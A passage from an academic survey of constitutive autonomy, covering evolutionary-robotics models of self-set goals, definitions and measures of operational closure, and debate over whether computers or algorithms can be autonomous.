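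The figures show that the energy and much of the explanation come from inside the people who move, but not yet that self-maintenance is the decisive factor. A rocket launched by a light touch on a button also uses vastly more energy than the touch supplies. The rocket's builders stored the fuel and arranged for the button to release it, whereas migrating birds find their own food and turn it into the muscles that carry them. Jonas drew the same contrast with the torpedo in 1953, and Barandiaran's case for a separate kind of causation depends on it as much as the case against robots did.

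## Simulated robots that were meant to set their own goals (2000–2022)

Building a machine that makes its own body has proved difficult. In 2003 Ezequiel Di Paolo, then at the University of Sussex, proposed looking instead for robots with self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving, an option the 2009 definition of agency left open. He and his colleagues worked with simulated robots, but judged that the early ones fell short of constitutive autonomy. Their reasons clarify what the theory requires in practice.

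### Breeding a controller

Evolutionary robotics designs robots by artificial selection. A program generates a population of random controllers, scores each one on a task, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the highest scorers. After many generations some controllers perform the task well, often in ways nobody planned. In *Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005) present the method as a scientific tool for studying minimal models of cognition.

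The controller is usually a small network of simulated neurons. The state *y*ⱼ of neuron *j* changes according to

τⱼ d*y*ⱼ/d*t* = −*y*ⱼ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*z*ᵢ + *I*ⱼ

Without any input, the state decays towards zero at a rate set by the time constant τⱼ. Each neuron *i* raises or lowers the state by its firing rate *z*ᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplied by the strength *w*ᵢⱼ of its connection to *j*. *I*ⱼ is the input from a sensor, if neuron *j* has one. Selection determines the time constants and connection strengths.

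With this method, a designer can leave more of a robot's behaviour unspecified. Instead of programming a robot to visit a green light when its battery is low, she can reward any robot that keeps its battery charged or goes on exploring indefinitely. Di Paolo and Iizuka think it too optimistic to expect that a long enough run with such a general goal would produce an autonomous robot, and they illustrate the difficulty with an experiment on learning.

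Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2003), in *An evolutionary ecological approach to the study of learning behaviour*, wanted a simulated wheeled robot to find a goal that it could not see from a distance. The landmark, a light, stood next to the goal in half the cases and far from it in the other half, so a robot that visited the light could find out which arrangement it was in and go straight to the goal on later trials. Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer had solved a one-dimensional version in 1994 by dividing the controller into separate subnetworks, a division that Tuci and colleagues suspected was unnecessary.

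When the score counted only how often a robot found the goal after the first trial, learning did not evolve. The population settled on a fixed strategy, such as always moving left, which succeeded half the time. On average, the light's position was uncorrelated with the goal's, so ignoring the light was safest. The researchers then rewarded robots for approaching the light in the early generations and later withdrew this extra reward. By then the robots went to the light first, so selection could favour those that used what they found there. Robots evolved that learned the relation between light and goal, even though their networks' connections stayed fixed throughout. This refuted the assumption that a network must change its connections to learn.

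Di Paolo and Iizuka see an apparent paradox. An autonomous system should in some sense build itself, yet more sophisticated behaviour may require the designer to intervene more, and more intelligently. The experiment supports this need for more intervention only for learning, and they extend it to autonomy by analogy. The paradox is compatible with the constitutive position, which allows an autonomous system to have a maker, but it is a reason not to judge a robot's autonomy by how little its designer did.

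Selection also tends to produce robots that cannot drop one goal and take up another. Experimenters vary the starting conditions from trial to trial, which favours controllers that nothing can distract or destabilise. As a result, evolved robots pursue their goal reliably, but they often hover around the target after they reach it.

### Recovering from inverted vision

In Ashby's homeostat, a unit changed its settings only when its magnet left the permitted range. Di Paolo (2000), in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, applied this principle to evolved robots. Connections changed only when a neuron's activity left its set bounds, and kept changing until the activity returned. Selection rewarded robots for approaching a long series of lights and for keeping their neurons within bounds.

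Di Paolo then swapped left and right in the robots' vision, which had never happened to them during evolution. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes*, a later model based on his, traces the idea to a 1962 experiment in which a person adapted to spectacles that distorted his vision. At first the robots could no longer approach lights. In most cases their neurons also went out of bounds, and the connections began to change. After performing poorly for a long time, robots adapted and approached the lights again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

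The rule that changes the connections contains no information about lights. It can still restore the right behaviour because selection had favoured robots in which approaching lights and internal stability went together. The inversion upset both, and connections that restored stability were likely to restore the behaviour as well. Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, call this outcome very likely but not necessary. A robot could also become internally stable while still moving away from every light, and then nothing would prompt it to change again.

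This mechanism comes closer than a hunger signal to what constitutive theorists want, because failing at the task disturbs the network that performs it. But a neuron that stays out of bounds does not die, and the robot, like the homeostat, reacts too late to count as adaptive. Di Paolo and Iizuka add that light is relevant to their later light-seeking robot only because selection made it so. An animal's foraging is tied much more closely to its needs, because the food it finds keeps its metabolism going.

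### An agent that gives itself orders

Di Paolo and Iizuka let a simulated robot choose between two goals it could pursue, in order to show what is wrong with this seemingly small step. They started from an experiment by Beer in which a simulated agent moves left and right along a line while an object falls towards it. The agent detects the object when it crosses any of a fan of rays. Beer's agent had to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

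Di Paolo and Iizuka added an external signal. The agent had to catch circles when the signal was 0 and diamonds when it was 1. They reduced each sensor to on or off, which made the shapes harder to tell apart, but they let the agent widen and narrow its fan of rays. The best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time with objects of many sizes.

They then replaced the external signal with the output of a two-neuron oscillator inside the agent. While no object is in view, this output rises and falls. When an object appears, the output settles at a high or low value, depending on where the oscillator was in its cycle. The agent now catches some circles and diamonds and avoids others, depending on its internal state and on when and where the object falls. Di Paolo and Iizuka had required behaviour to depend on both the agent and its surroundings, because an agent that only reacts to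 its surroundings is controlled by them, and one that ignores them has nothing to determine itself against.

They still deny that this agent is autonomous. The oscillator could send its signal remotely from another room, and the agent would behave exactly as before. A module has replaced the human controller, and it counts as part of the agent only because the designers say so. Spreading the same switching function across the whole network, so that no separate module could be identified, would not make the agent autonomous either. They conclude that autonomy is a property of how a system is organised, not a function it performs.

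A part's location does not determine whether it belongs to a system, so the image of the other room proves less than it suggests. If surgeons could keep a patient's pancreas alive in the next room and pipe her blood through it, it would still be part of how her body regulates itself. The pancreas differs from the oscillator because it needs the body's blood supply and the body needs its insulin. The oscillator and the catching network influence each other, since the agent's movements change what it sees, but neither needs the other to keep running. The network already caught shapes successfully before the oscillator was added. The objection is therefore that the agent lacks operational closure.

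Opponents of the constitutive view can also deny that this agent is autonomous. Castelfranchi would require a reason behind each choice, and the phase of an oscillator is not a reason. The example gives good reason to think that issuing one's own instructions is not enough for autonomy, but it does not show that self-production is the further requirement.

### A lasting preference for one of two lights

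In a companion model, Iizuka and Di Paolo tried to produce a choice without a component that makes it. They wanted to model a preference that lasts a long time but can change, like a taste for spicy food. The paper's title refers to Spinoza's doctrine that each thing strives to persevere in its being. Iizuka and Di Paolo translated this into Ashby's terms: an agent is in tension while its connections are changing and satisfied while they stay the same.

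The agent is a round, wheeled robot with ten neurons and separate sensors for two kinds of light, A and B. Each internal neuron has two permitted ranges of firing rate, 0.15 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.85. One range belongs to light A and the other to light B, and the assignment differs between neurons so as not to favour either light. The connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* changes by

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ *z*ᵢ *p*(*z*ⱼ)

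where ηᵢⱼ is a learning rate that selection has fixed. The function *p* is zero while neuron *j* fires within either range, so the connection stays as it is. Outside the ranges, *p* is positive or negative, whichever moves the firing rate towards the nearer range.

Iizuka and Di Paolo selected robots for approaching a light while their neurons stayed in the ranges for that light. When both lights were on, one blinked, and the robot had to go to the steady one. After evolution, they removed this cue and presented two steady lights 100 times in a row, in random positions. The robot approached light B for about the first 25 presentations, then light A for about 35 before it switched again. It switched lights four times in total.

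The researchers ran several tests to find out what kept a preference in place. When they froze the connections at the 20th or the 50th presentation, the agent stayed with the light it preferred at that point, so the switches in this run depended on changes in the connections. They also swapped the two lights while the agent was approaching A. If the swap came early, the agent turned and followed A to its new position, but if it came late, the agent went to B, which was by then very close. When they removed A during the approach, leaving only B, the agent usually did not go to B, even though selection had rewarded it for approaching single lights.

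The most informative test measured how much the agent's choice depended on the positions of the lights. Iizuka and Di Paolo returned the agent to the state it had been in at a given presentation, placed the lights at many angles, and recorded which one it approached. From its state at the 20th presentation, it went to B almost wherever the lights were. From its state at the 50th, it went to A for all but a small region of positions. At the 25th and the 95th, its choice varied with the positions. The agent thus alternated between being committed to one light and being open to either, depending on where they were placed.

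The surroundings also affected how often the agent switched preference. With lights in random positions, it switched 1.16 times per 100 presentations on average, so the run with four changes was not typical, although the average counts only preferences that lasted more than three visits. When each new pair of lights appeared at the same distance and angles from the agent, the average fell to 0.25. Di Paolo and Iizuka infer that one should not measure autonomy by how much of a system's behaviour has internal causes, because all behaviour always has both internal and external causes. They suggest looking instead at whether a system can move between commitment and openness.

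Di Paolo and Iizuka answer "Not yet" to the question of whether the light-preference agent is autonomous. The agent does not generate its own identity. Its body, sensors and network layout are stable rather than precarious, and the designers chose the permitted ranges arbitrarily. Iizuka and Di Paolo call the agent's autonomy "severely limited" because it only switches between goals that others provided. They hoped for a later agent whose stable regions would result from its own activity.

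The rule for changing connections is open to the same objection as the oscillator, since nothing the agent does maintains the rule and a computer in another room could apply it. The preference has no single location in the network, but this does not answer the objection, because Di Paolo and Iizuka had already argued that spreading a function out is not enough. The improvement is that the agent's behaviour and its internal stability now support each other.

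Di Paolo and Iizuka presented these robots as models of autonomy rather than real cases of it. A model, unlike a real case (an "instantiation"), may leave out most of a phenomenon and still help to explain it. Simulating a single agent is enough to show that a mechanism is sufficient for some behaviour, and this simulation showed that a preference can last and change without a component that stores it. It cannot show that animals form preferences in the same way, or that either light matters to the robot. It also does not show how common such agents are, because Iizuka and Di Paolo found them hard to evolve and analysed only one.

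The result is also somewhat awkward for the constitutive side, because commitment and openness appeared in an agent that produced none of its own parts. Constitutive autonomy therefore isn't necessary for either. Someone who defines autonomy by behaviour can count the experiment as a success.

### Who decides what the agent is?

Artificial selection seems unsuited to evolving a system that constitutes its own identity, because the experimenter decides in advance what counts as an individual. Froese and Di Paolo (2008) discuss this problem and a related objection from Alvaro Moreno's research group in San Sebastián in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?* The group argues that simulated robots are built from inert parts, whereas living things are made of molecules that are active by nature and can combine to produce new kinds of activity. It therefore expects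 artificial autonomy to come from chemistry, not evolutionary robotics.

Froese and Di Paolo accept this for metabolism, but reply that the activity of a nervous system might be autonomous in its own way, and that a model can be useful without reproducing the material it represents. They propose to stop calling the evolved thing an agent, so as not to decide in advance what the agent is. Instead, they say, the experimenter should select components and starting conditions from which a self-constituting system might emerge, and then check in each case whether one has.

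The test model has two identical components that move along a line. Each has a three-neuron network and a single sensor, which is on only while the two overlap. The sensor gives no information about the other component's direction or speed. Selection favours pairs that come into contact as far as possible from where they started. In successful pairs, the components find each other, settle on a direction and travel together, repeatedly crossing as they go.

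A playback test shows that this pattern depends on the two components responding to each other live. Froese and Di Paolo recorded one component's movements during a successful run, then repeated the run from the same starting conditions with the recording in that component's place. The other component met the recording a few times, passed it and headed off in the opposite direction. This mutual dependence resembles operational closure between two processes. The pattern is also precarious in a limited sense, because a component that loses contact drifts towards a steady state and stops oscillating.

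The researchers judge that the pair still falls short of constitutive autonomy, because there is nothing else on the line for it to interact with and its movement makes no clear difference to whether it holds together. They suggest adding other objects, so that the pair would have to behave in certain ways to survive as a pair. Under this proposal, the experimenter no longer declares what the agent is, but she still selects for the kind of coordination she hopes to find. Constitutive theorists can accept this selection because they judge a system by what sustains it now.

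### Habits that sustain themselves

A single robot could have self-sustaining organisation in its habits. A habit persists because an agent keeps repeating it, and it fades if the agent stops. Supporters of sensorimotor autonomy think habits may play the role in behaviour that the cell plays in biology. Barandiaran had laid the basis for this view in 2003 by defining behavioural autonomy as "hierarchically decoupled" from metabolism. In his later account with Moreno, metabolism builds and maintains the nervous system but interferes little with its moment-to-moment activity, so this activity can have an organisation of its own.

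*Sensorimotor agency*, a book chapter on the enactive approach to perception, uses this idea to explain agents whose interests go beyond survival. In this account, an agent's acts make it an individual. A network of sensorimotor schemes (organised ways of sensing and moving) can meet the conditions for agency if the schemes are precarious and stabilise one another.

Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran built a computer model of such habits in 2014, which they called the iterant deformable sensorimotor medium. At each moment, the readings of a robot's sensors and motors define a point in an abstract space. As the robot moves, the program leaves markers in this space that record how the motors were changing at each point. When the robot later comes near a marker, the marker pushes the motors to change in the same way again. Every marker loses weight over time but gains weight when the robot passes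 close to it. A pattern of behaviour that keeps bringing the robot back to the same markers therefore maintains the markers that produce it. If the robot stops performing a pattern, its markers lose weight and the pattern fades.

This design answers one of the complaints about the light-preference agent, because the robot's own history determines which patterns become stable. It also makes the theory easier to test, because an experimenter can inspect the markers, delete some and see whether the rest survive. She can therefore identify the self-sustaining structure independently of the robot's behaviour.

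Egbert later applied Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition of agency to structures in this model. He argued that some qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to environmental changes in ways that benefit their viability. He compared this adaptation with two kinds of bacterial navigation, one that depends on metabolism and one that does not. The comparison matters because an adaptation might help a habit survive without responding to the habit's condition.

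Two difficulties remain. First, the markers decay because the program subtracts from their weight, so the habit may only represent something precarious rather than be precarious itself. The same doubt applies to the simulated membrane of 1974. Second, the individual that Egbert identified is a structure in the robot's behaviour, not the robot itself. If that structure has a goal, it is to continue existing, and pursuing it could conflict with another habit in the same robot or wear out the robot's motors.

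*Sensorimotor agency* gives a partial answer by requiring that schemes stabilise one another, which makes the agent a whole network and not a single habit. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama develop this idea into an account of error, in which behaviour goes wrong when goals and sensorimotor schemes that depend on one another fall out of coordination. Their main example is that infants between 7 and 12 months old who have found a toy in one place often keep searching there after watching someone hide it in another.

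Rachel Wood and Di Paolo had already simulated this error in 2007. According to Iizuka and Di Paolo, the two-region mechanism of the light-preference agent was enough to reproduce both the infants' mistakes and how these mistakes disappear with age. But programmers had fixed those regions, so the infants' behaviour is compatible with norms that a designer supplied and gives no independent evidence that a system has to make its own norms.

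## Defining and measuring closure, and whether a computer can have it (1991–2026)

Di Paolo and Iizuka argued that their oscillator-driven robot lacked operational closure, and so was not autonomous, because neither part of its controller needed the other to keep running. Such judgments depend on what it takes for one process to sustain another, which Varela's 1979 definition leaves fairly open. Biologists and mathematicians have since proposed stricter definitions of closure, and some have tried to measure autonomy numerically. A stricter definition also makes it easier to tell whether computers cannot have closure or engineers have just never built one that does.

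### Rosen's closure to efficient causation

In *Life Itself* (1991), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen borrowed two terms from Aristotle. The material cause of a change is the stuff that changes, and the efficient cause is whatever brings the change about. When an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a reaction) breaks down sugar, the sugar is the material cause and the enzyme is the efficient cause. An organism takes in material causes as food. According to *Life as Plasmas* (2026), Rosen's condition for life is that the organism must synthesise every efficient cause it needs. He called this closure to efficient causation.

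The condition seems to lead to a regress. Enzymes wear out, so a cell needs something to replace them, and then something to replace the replacers. Rosen's answer was a model he called the (M,R)-system, for metabolism and repair. It has three functions:

- Metabolism, *f*, turns nutrients *a* into products *b*, so *f*(*a*) = *b*.
- Repair, Φ, uses those products to make the metabolism again, so Φ(*b*) = *f*.
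- Replication, β, uses the metabolism to make the repair process again, so β(*f*) = Φ.

This leaves nothing to produce β. Rosen showed that the system needs no fourth function if, for each possible metabolism *f*, exactly one repair process would make *f* out of *b*. In that case *f* and *b* together determine Φ, so the products of metabolism can serve as β and the loop of production closes. This is a strong mathematical condition, and real chemistry may not meet it.

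The biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr proposed a more realistic version in 2021. Jaeger uses it in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) to explain how cells make themselves. Metabolism produces large molecules such as proteins. The conditions inside the cell allow these molecules to fold and assemble into working parts. Some of these parts move substances across the membrane, which maintains those conditions.

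Rosen's condition is stricter than the test Varela, Maturana and Uribe set in 1974 because it makes no exception for components like the catalyst in their grid model, which nothing on the grid produces.

### Constraints that maintain one another

A later definition brings in time explicitly. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, distinguish processes from constraints. Processes are the changes that matter and energy undergo as they flow through a system. A constraint affects a process but stays the same while doing so, as a pipe directs water without turning into anything else. In their definition, *C* constrains a process over a period τ if two conditions hold:

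1. The process runs differently with *C* than without it.
2. The feature of *C* that makes the difference does not change during τ.

Constraints can depend on one another. For example, an enzyme depends on a ribosome because the ribosome acts on the process that builds the enzyme. A set of constraints has closure if each member depends on at least one other member and helps maintain at least one other. A much simplified cell with three constraints is enough to show this.

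| Constraint | Process it acts on | What this process maintains |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | Turning nutrients into fatty molecules | The membrane |
| Membrane | The spread of molecules, which it keeps close together inside | The ribosomes, whose parts must meet in order to assemble |
| Ribosome | Joining amino acids into proteins | The enzyme |

A single reaction takes a fraction of a second and leaves the enzyme unchanged. Over hours or days the enzyme degrades, and a ribosome has to build another. The enzyme is therefore a constraint at the scale of a second and a product at the scale of a day. A cell can make itself without paradox because no part has to produce itself while it is working. The cell is precarious as well as closed. If the ribosomes disappeared, the existing enzymes would keep working for a while, but the cell could not replace them, so the membrane would decay and new ribosomes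 could not form.

The idea owes much to the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who described a cycle of work and constraints in 2000. In an engine, the cylinder is a constraint that turns a release of energy into work, because it makes expanding gas push a piston instead of spreading in all directions. Someone had to do work to build that cylinder, whereas a cell uses the work that its constraints make possible to rebuild those constraints.

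This makes the objection to value modules more precise. A robot's low-battery sensor constrains the robot's behaviour, because it affects that behaviour without changing while it does so. But none of the processes it affects builds or repairs any part of the robot, and nothing the robot does maintains the sensor. A cell's sugar sensor, by contrast, affects processes that build or repair parts of the cell, and the cell's own activity maintains the sensor.

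### Why a candle flame fails

A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat vaporises the wax it burns. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) point out in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* that the flame can recover from a small puff of air, because the temperature rises and the upward flow of air resumes.

However, the heat and the burning are processes, and the reaction uses up the vapour that feeds it. The wick is a constraint, because it draws up liquid wax while hardly changing from one second to the next. But the flame does not make or repair the wick, and eventually burns it away. The flame therefore has a closed circle of processes without closure of constraints. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) makes a similar but weaker claim about tornadoes and the water cycle, that such systems do not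 necessarily have closure of constraints.

That caution is reasonable, because the rising current of air round a flame is harder to classify. It brings in oxygen, keeps roughly the same shape while individual molecules pass through, and lasts only because the flame burns, so it looks like a constraint that helps to maintain itself. A defender of the theory can reply that closure requires several constraints that maintain one another. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, but acknowledge a controversy over whether systems like flames have some simpler kind of self-determination. The philosopher Justin Garson has objected that closure of constraints also applies to many simple systems nobody would call alive.

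Whether a system passes the test for closure can depend on how its constraints are counted. A river bed channels water, and the moving water keeps the bed clear of silt. If the bed counts as one constraint, the river fails the test. But if the two banks count separately, the river might pass, because each bank helps confine the current that keeps the channel beside the other from silting up. The theory needs a rule for when two structures count as separate constraints. This is less of a problem in a cell, because enzymes and membranes do different things to different processes.

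*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* does not distinguish constraints from processes, on the grounds that constraints change like any other process given enough time. It maps which processes enable which others, so nothing has to be classed as a constraint on one timescale and a process on another. Such a map is easier to draw, but it leaves out the distinction that separated the flame from the cell.

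*A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) keeps the distinction and states it as an equation. It begins with a field φ, meaning quantities that vary from place to place, and an interface such as a membrane, whose position depends on φ. An operator 𝒜 stands for everything the system does to the field while the slowly changing rules stay fixed. Closure is then the condition

𝒜(φ) = φ

The processes act on the field and return the same field, and therefore the same interface. The equation has at least one solution under fairly general mathematical conditions. It can have several, so the same rules may allow a system to stay unchanged in more than one way.

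### Autonomy in bits

None of these definitions yields a quantity. In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) noted that hardly anyone had tried to measure autonomy, and tentatively proposed a measure. They started from the idea that an autonomous system should not be controlled by its surroundings and should determine its own next state.

The measure uses entropy, *H*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. If *V*ₜ is the state of the system at time *t*, *E*ₜ is the state of its environment, and *m* is the number of past steps to take into account, then the autonomy of the system is

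*A*ₘ = *H*(*V*ₜ | *E*ₜ₋₁, …, *E*ₜ₋ₘ) − *H*(*V*ₜ | *V*ₜ₋₁, *E*ₜ₋₁, …, *E*ₜ₋ₘ)

The first term is the uncertainty about the system's state given the recent history of the environment. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the system's previous state is also known. The difference is how much knowing the previous state reduces the uncertainty.

Suppose the system is a lamp that is either on or off, and the environment is a series of fair coin tosses. The table compares five rules for the lamp, with *m* = 1. It also gives *A*\*, a simpler quantity that leaves out the environment and measures only how much information the lamp's previous state gives about its next one. Where the lamp's state depends on its starting state, both starting states are equally likely.

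| Rule for the lamp | *A*₁ | *A*\* |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last coin toss | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Switch at every step | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Go on or off at random | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Stay off | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Switch only if the last toss was heads | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Under this measure, a system correctly scores nothing for obeying its environment or behaving at random. But a blinking lamp gets the highest possible score for a two-state system, and a lamp that never changes scores zero. An organism that held its temperature perfectly constant would also score zero if temperature were the only thing recorded, although holding it constant may take a lot of work. The formula covers only how one state leads to the next, not what maintains the parts, so a high score is no evidence of constitutive autonomy.

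In the last row, the lamp's past and the coin toss together determine the next state, but either one alone gives an observer no information about it. Bertschinger and colleagues call such an interaction synergetic, and conclude that its result cannot be attributed to the system or the environment alone.

Autonomy is also harder to measure when the system affects its surroundings. Suppose the lamp and a second light outside it both switch at every step and always match. The lamp might be following its own rhythm while the outside light follows the lamp, or the lamp might be following the outside light. Both cases would produce the same records. *A*₁ gives zero in both, because the outside light's last state predicts the lamp's next one, while *A*\* gives one bit in both. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend *A*ₘ when the system cannot influence its environment and *A*\* when it fully controls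 it, but an observer has to know which case applies.

She can find out by turning the lamp off by hand while the outside light is on. A lamp with its own rhythm will come on at the next step, but one that follows the outside light will stay off. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore defined a causal version of the measure for cases where the structure of the interactions is known. This version does not work for synergetic interactions, and like the original measure, it can be applied only after someone has separated the system from its surroundings. Enactivists expect a theory of autonomy to explain that separation.

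### Equal behaviour, different wiring

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (2021), the neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis tested whether such measures identify the same systems. She evolved small simulated agents to follow a path on which symbols indicated left or right turns. Each agent could have up to four hidden units, which were either on or off and connected its sensors to its motors. Selection could change both the wiring and what each unit did.

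Albantakis evolved 50 populations on each of three versions of the task. In the easy version, each symbol always had the same meaning. In the other two, which used two and four symbols, the meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so an agent had to learn and remember them or work around the problem, which took extra time. Every population in the easy version produced an agent that completed all the paths, as did 31 in the two-symbol version and 16 in the four-symbol version. She compared these 97 successful agents.

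The original measure, calculated over four past steps, was close to zero for agents in the easy version and about one bit for those in the harder ones, with very little variation within each version. The bit probably represented the agents' memory of what the symbols meant. Nils Bertschinger had found a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory in an earlier report. Counting this memory as autonomy is awkward, because the agents learned the meaning from the environment. If the calculation went back far enough to include that learning, the score might fall to zero. Albantakis argues that memory should still count towards autonomy, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

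The causal version, by contrast, varied considerably among agents that did the same task equally well, depending on how evolution had wired them. So did integrated information, or Φ, which measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another as a whole. Φ is zero for any network without loops between units, and in all three versions of the task some successful agents had loops and others did not. The share of an agent's actions that its hidden units caused did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy.

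Albantakis concludes that two systems can behave identically and still differ widely in autonomy. Her data show that the measures diverge, but not which one should be called autonomy, because a quantity calculated from a network's wiring is bound to vary when the wiring does. A roboticist who cares about behavioural autonomy can accept all her numbers and still hold that agents with equal performance are equally autonomous. As Albantakis acknowledges, her results give constitutive theorists only limited support. Her agents keep the same structure throughout their lives, so the study does not address self-maintenance.

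### A glider in the Game of Life

Bertschinger and colleagues also applied their measure to gliders, which are patterns in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. Each square of its grid is live or dead. At each step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. A glider consists of five live squares. At each step two of them become dead and two dead squares become live, and after four steps the same shape reappears one square further along the diagonal.

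In papers from 2014 and 2015, Randall Beer used the glider to test whether the theory of autopoiesis could be made precise. He described it as a network of processes. Each process turns a square on or off or leaves it unchanged, and depends on squares that other processes have just produced. On this description, the network constructs itself and maintains its own boundary. Beer then worked out which arrangements of surrounding squares would destroy a glider, which it would survive, and how it would change each time it survived. For Maturana and Varela, these possible responses make up a system's cognitive domain, or everything it can be said to know.

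Beer's analysis applies the theory exactly, down to single squares, and shows how weak its requirements are. Di Paolo and Thompson had required precariousness in order to exclude frozen patterns, but this condition does not obviously exclude them in the Game of Life. The simplest frozen pattern is a two-by-two block of live squares. Each square stays live because the other three are live, and on its own it would die at the next step. If one square goes missing, the other three restore it. Under a literal reading of the definition, the block is therefore closed, precarious and able to repair itself.

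An enactivist can object that nothing physical is at risk. The computer executes the rules for birth and death in the same way, and the memory that stores the four squares would be just as intact if they were all dead. A cell's molecules fall apart unless the cell does work, whereas simulated molecules fall apart only because the computer does work to delete them. The same objection applies to the simulated membrane of 1974 and to the fading markers in Egbert and Barandiaran's model of habits.

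This objection assumes that precariousness is a physical condition. Anyone who thinks that only organisation matters, as Maturana and Varela did when they said the same organisation could exist in different materials, can reply that a glider exists in the space of the grid and is precarious there. The dispute over simulated cells depends on whether precariousness has to be physical, and closer study of a simulation won't settle that.

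### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

Varela held that a system is either autopoietic or not, while Boden thought autonomy came in degrees. Collier (2002), in *What is Autonomy?*, sides with Boden. He defines an autonomous system as one that uses its own information to change itself and its surroundings in ways that help it survive. Its degree of autonomy depends on how its internal organisation compares with that of its interactions. He objects that autopoiesis and Rosen's closure both made autonomous systems closed to outside information.

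The psychologist Mark Bickhard put flames at the bottom of a scale. A candle flame helps maintain the conditions it needs, but in only one way. A bacterium can keep swimming when conditions are improving and change direction when they are not, so it also maintains its ability to maintain itself. On this view, a flame and a cell differ in how many ways they can respond to threats, and one can imagine intermediate cases.

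Moreno and colleagues agree that a theory should explain how living things became more autonomous, which a fixed organisation cannot do. But they find Boden's criterion hard to apply, because many single-celled organisms repair and reshape themselves more thoroughly than large animals do. They suggest looking at the range of interactions a system can control and how many levels of regulation it has. By this standard, an animal with a nervous system is more autonomous than a sponge or an ant colony, even though all three consist of self-producing parts. Farnsworth's *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (2018) proposes counting the goal-directed control loops nested inside one another.

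The two sides are partly answering different questions. Once someone has listed a set of constraints, the set is either closed or not, but how much a closed system can do with its surroundings is a matter of degree. Farnsworth combines the two questions by requiring both closure and an internal goal before counting anything. The two sides disagree most about systems that are nearly closed. A protocell that makes its own membrane but relies on a chemist for one catalyst has no closure by Montévil and Mossio's definition if that catalyst counts as one of its constraints. Yet it produces far more of itself than a robot does, and a theory that gives both the same score omits this difference, which matters to anyone studying the origin of life.

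### Can a computer simulate a closed system?

Rosen claimed that no Turing machine could fully simulate a system closed to efficient causation, and therefore that no computer could fully simulate an organism, even in principle. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape by following fixed rules. Specifying *f* requires Φ, specifying Φ requires β, and β depends on *b*, which *f* produces. Rosen held that an algorithm must define each thing in terms of what it has already defined, so it could never start on this circle of definitions.

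Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued in 2006 that Rosen's proof was wrong and that he had left some of his central notions ill-defined. In 2009 Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart wrote closure to efficient causation as an expression in the lambda calculus, a formal system in which functions can operate on functions, including themselves. Because the lambda calculus can express exactly what a Turing machine can compute, they concluded that a computer could in principle simulate such closure, although they suspected that living things might have further properties that would be harder to compute.

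Circular definitions are routine in programming, where a function can call itself and a program can print its own source code. Rosen's claim is therefore a poor reason to think that computers cannot model organisms. Even if it were correct, it would not settle the question of autonomy, because a computer that simulates a cell perfectly may still depend on a technician for every part, and a computer could conceivably maintain itself without simulating any cell.

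### What separates an organism from an algorithm

Moreno's group in San Sebastián contrasts a robot's inert parts with a cell's active molecules, and also identifies a difference in organisation. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argue that in the simplest organisms, building the body and acting on the surroundings are two aspects of a single organisation. A bacterium swims using the same metabolism that makes its parts, whereas the processes that make a robot's body are entirely different from those that move it.

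Moreno and colleagues also argue that if engineers specify a system completely, either its actions don't change what it is, so it does not make itself, or they do, and it is no longer what the engineers specified. This supports the limited conclusion that nobody can build an autonomous system by permanently fixing every detail. A designer could still set up the starting conditions, as Froese and Ziemke recommended. Moreno and colleagues say that a truly autonomous artefact might deserve to be called alive.

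Jaeger, a philosopher and biologist in Vienna, draws a harder line. He sees three differences between organisms and algorithms:

- **Self-manufacture.** An organism makes itself and so sets its own goals, the most basic of which is to stay alive. An outside agent provides an algorithm's target and the computing environment in which it runs.
- **Embodiment.** Nobody can separate an organism's instructions from its physical workings, whereas engineers design computers to keep software and hardware as independent as possible.
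- **The size of the world.** Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and it is often unclear what the problem is. An algorithm lives in a small world that consists entirely of well-defined data.

He concludes that an algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, also citing the separation of software from hardware. They ask whether the machine or its maker would judge if the machine's actions had succeeded.

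Jaeger's argument depends mainly on self-manufacture, and it needs the premise discussed earlier, that only a self-producing system can have goals of its own. A critic who rejects that premise can accept his description of cells but reject his conclusions about algorithms. The point about embodiment is accurate for ordinary computers, since a program can move to another machine and running it does nothing to repair the chips. But engineers chose this design for convenience, so the point does not show that every physical computing device must be like this.

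The third difference bears more on behavioural autonomy. A program connected to cameras or the internet receives data about the same messy world organisms live in, and experiments can test how well it copes. The program could succeed without being self-producing, and its goals could still be its own if it failed.

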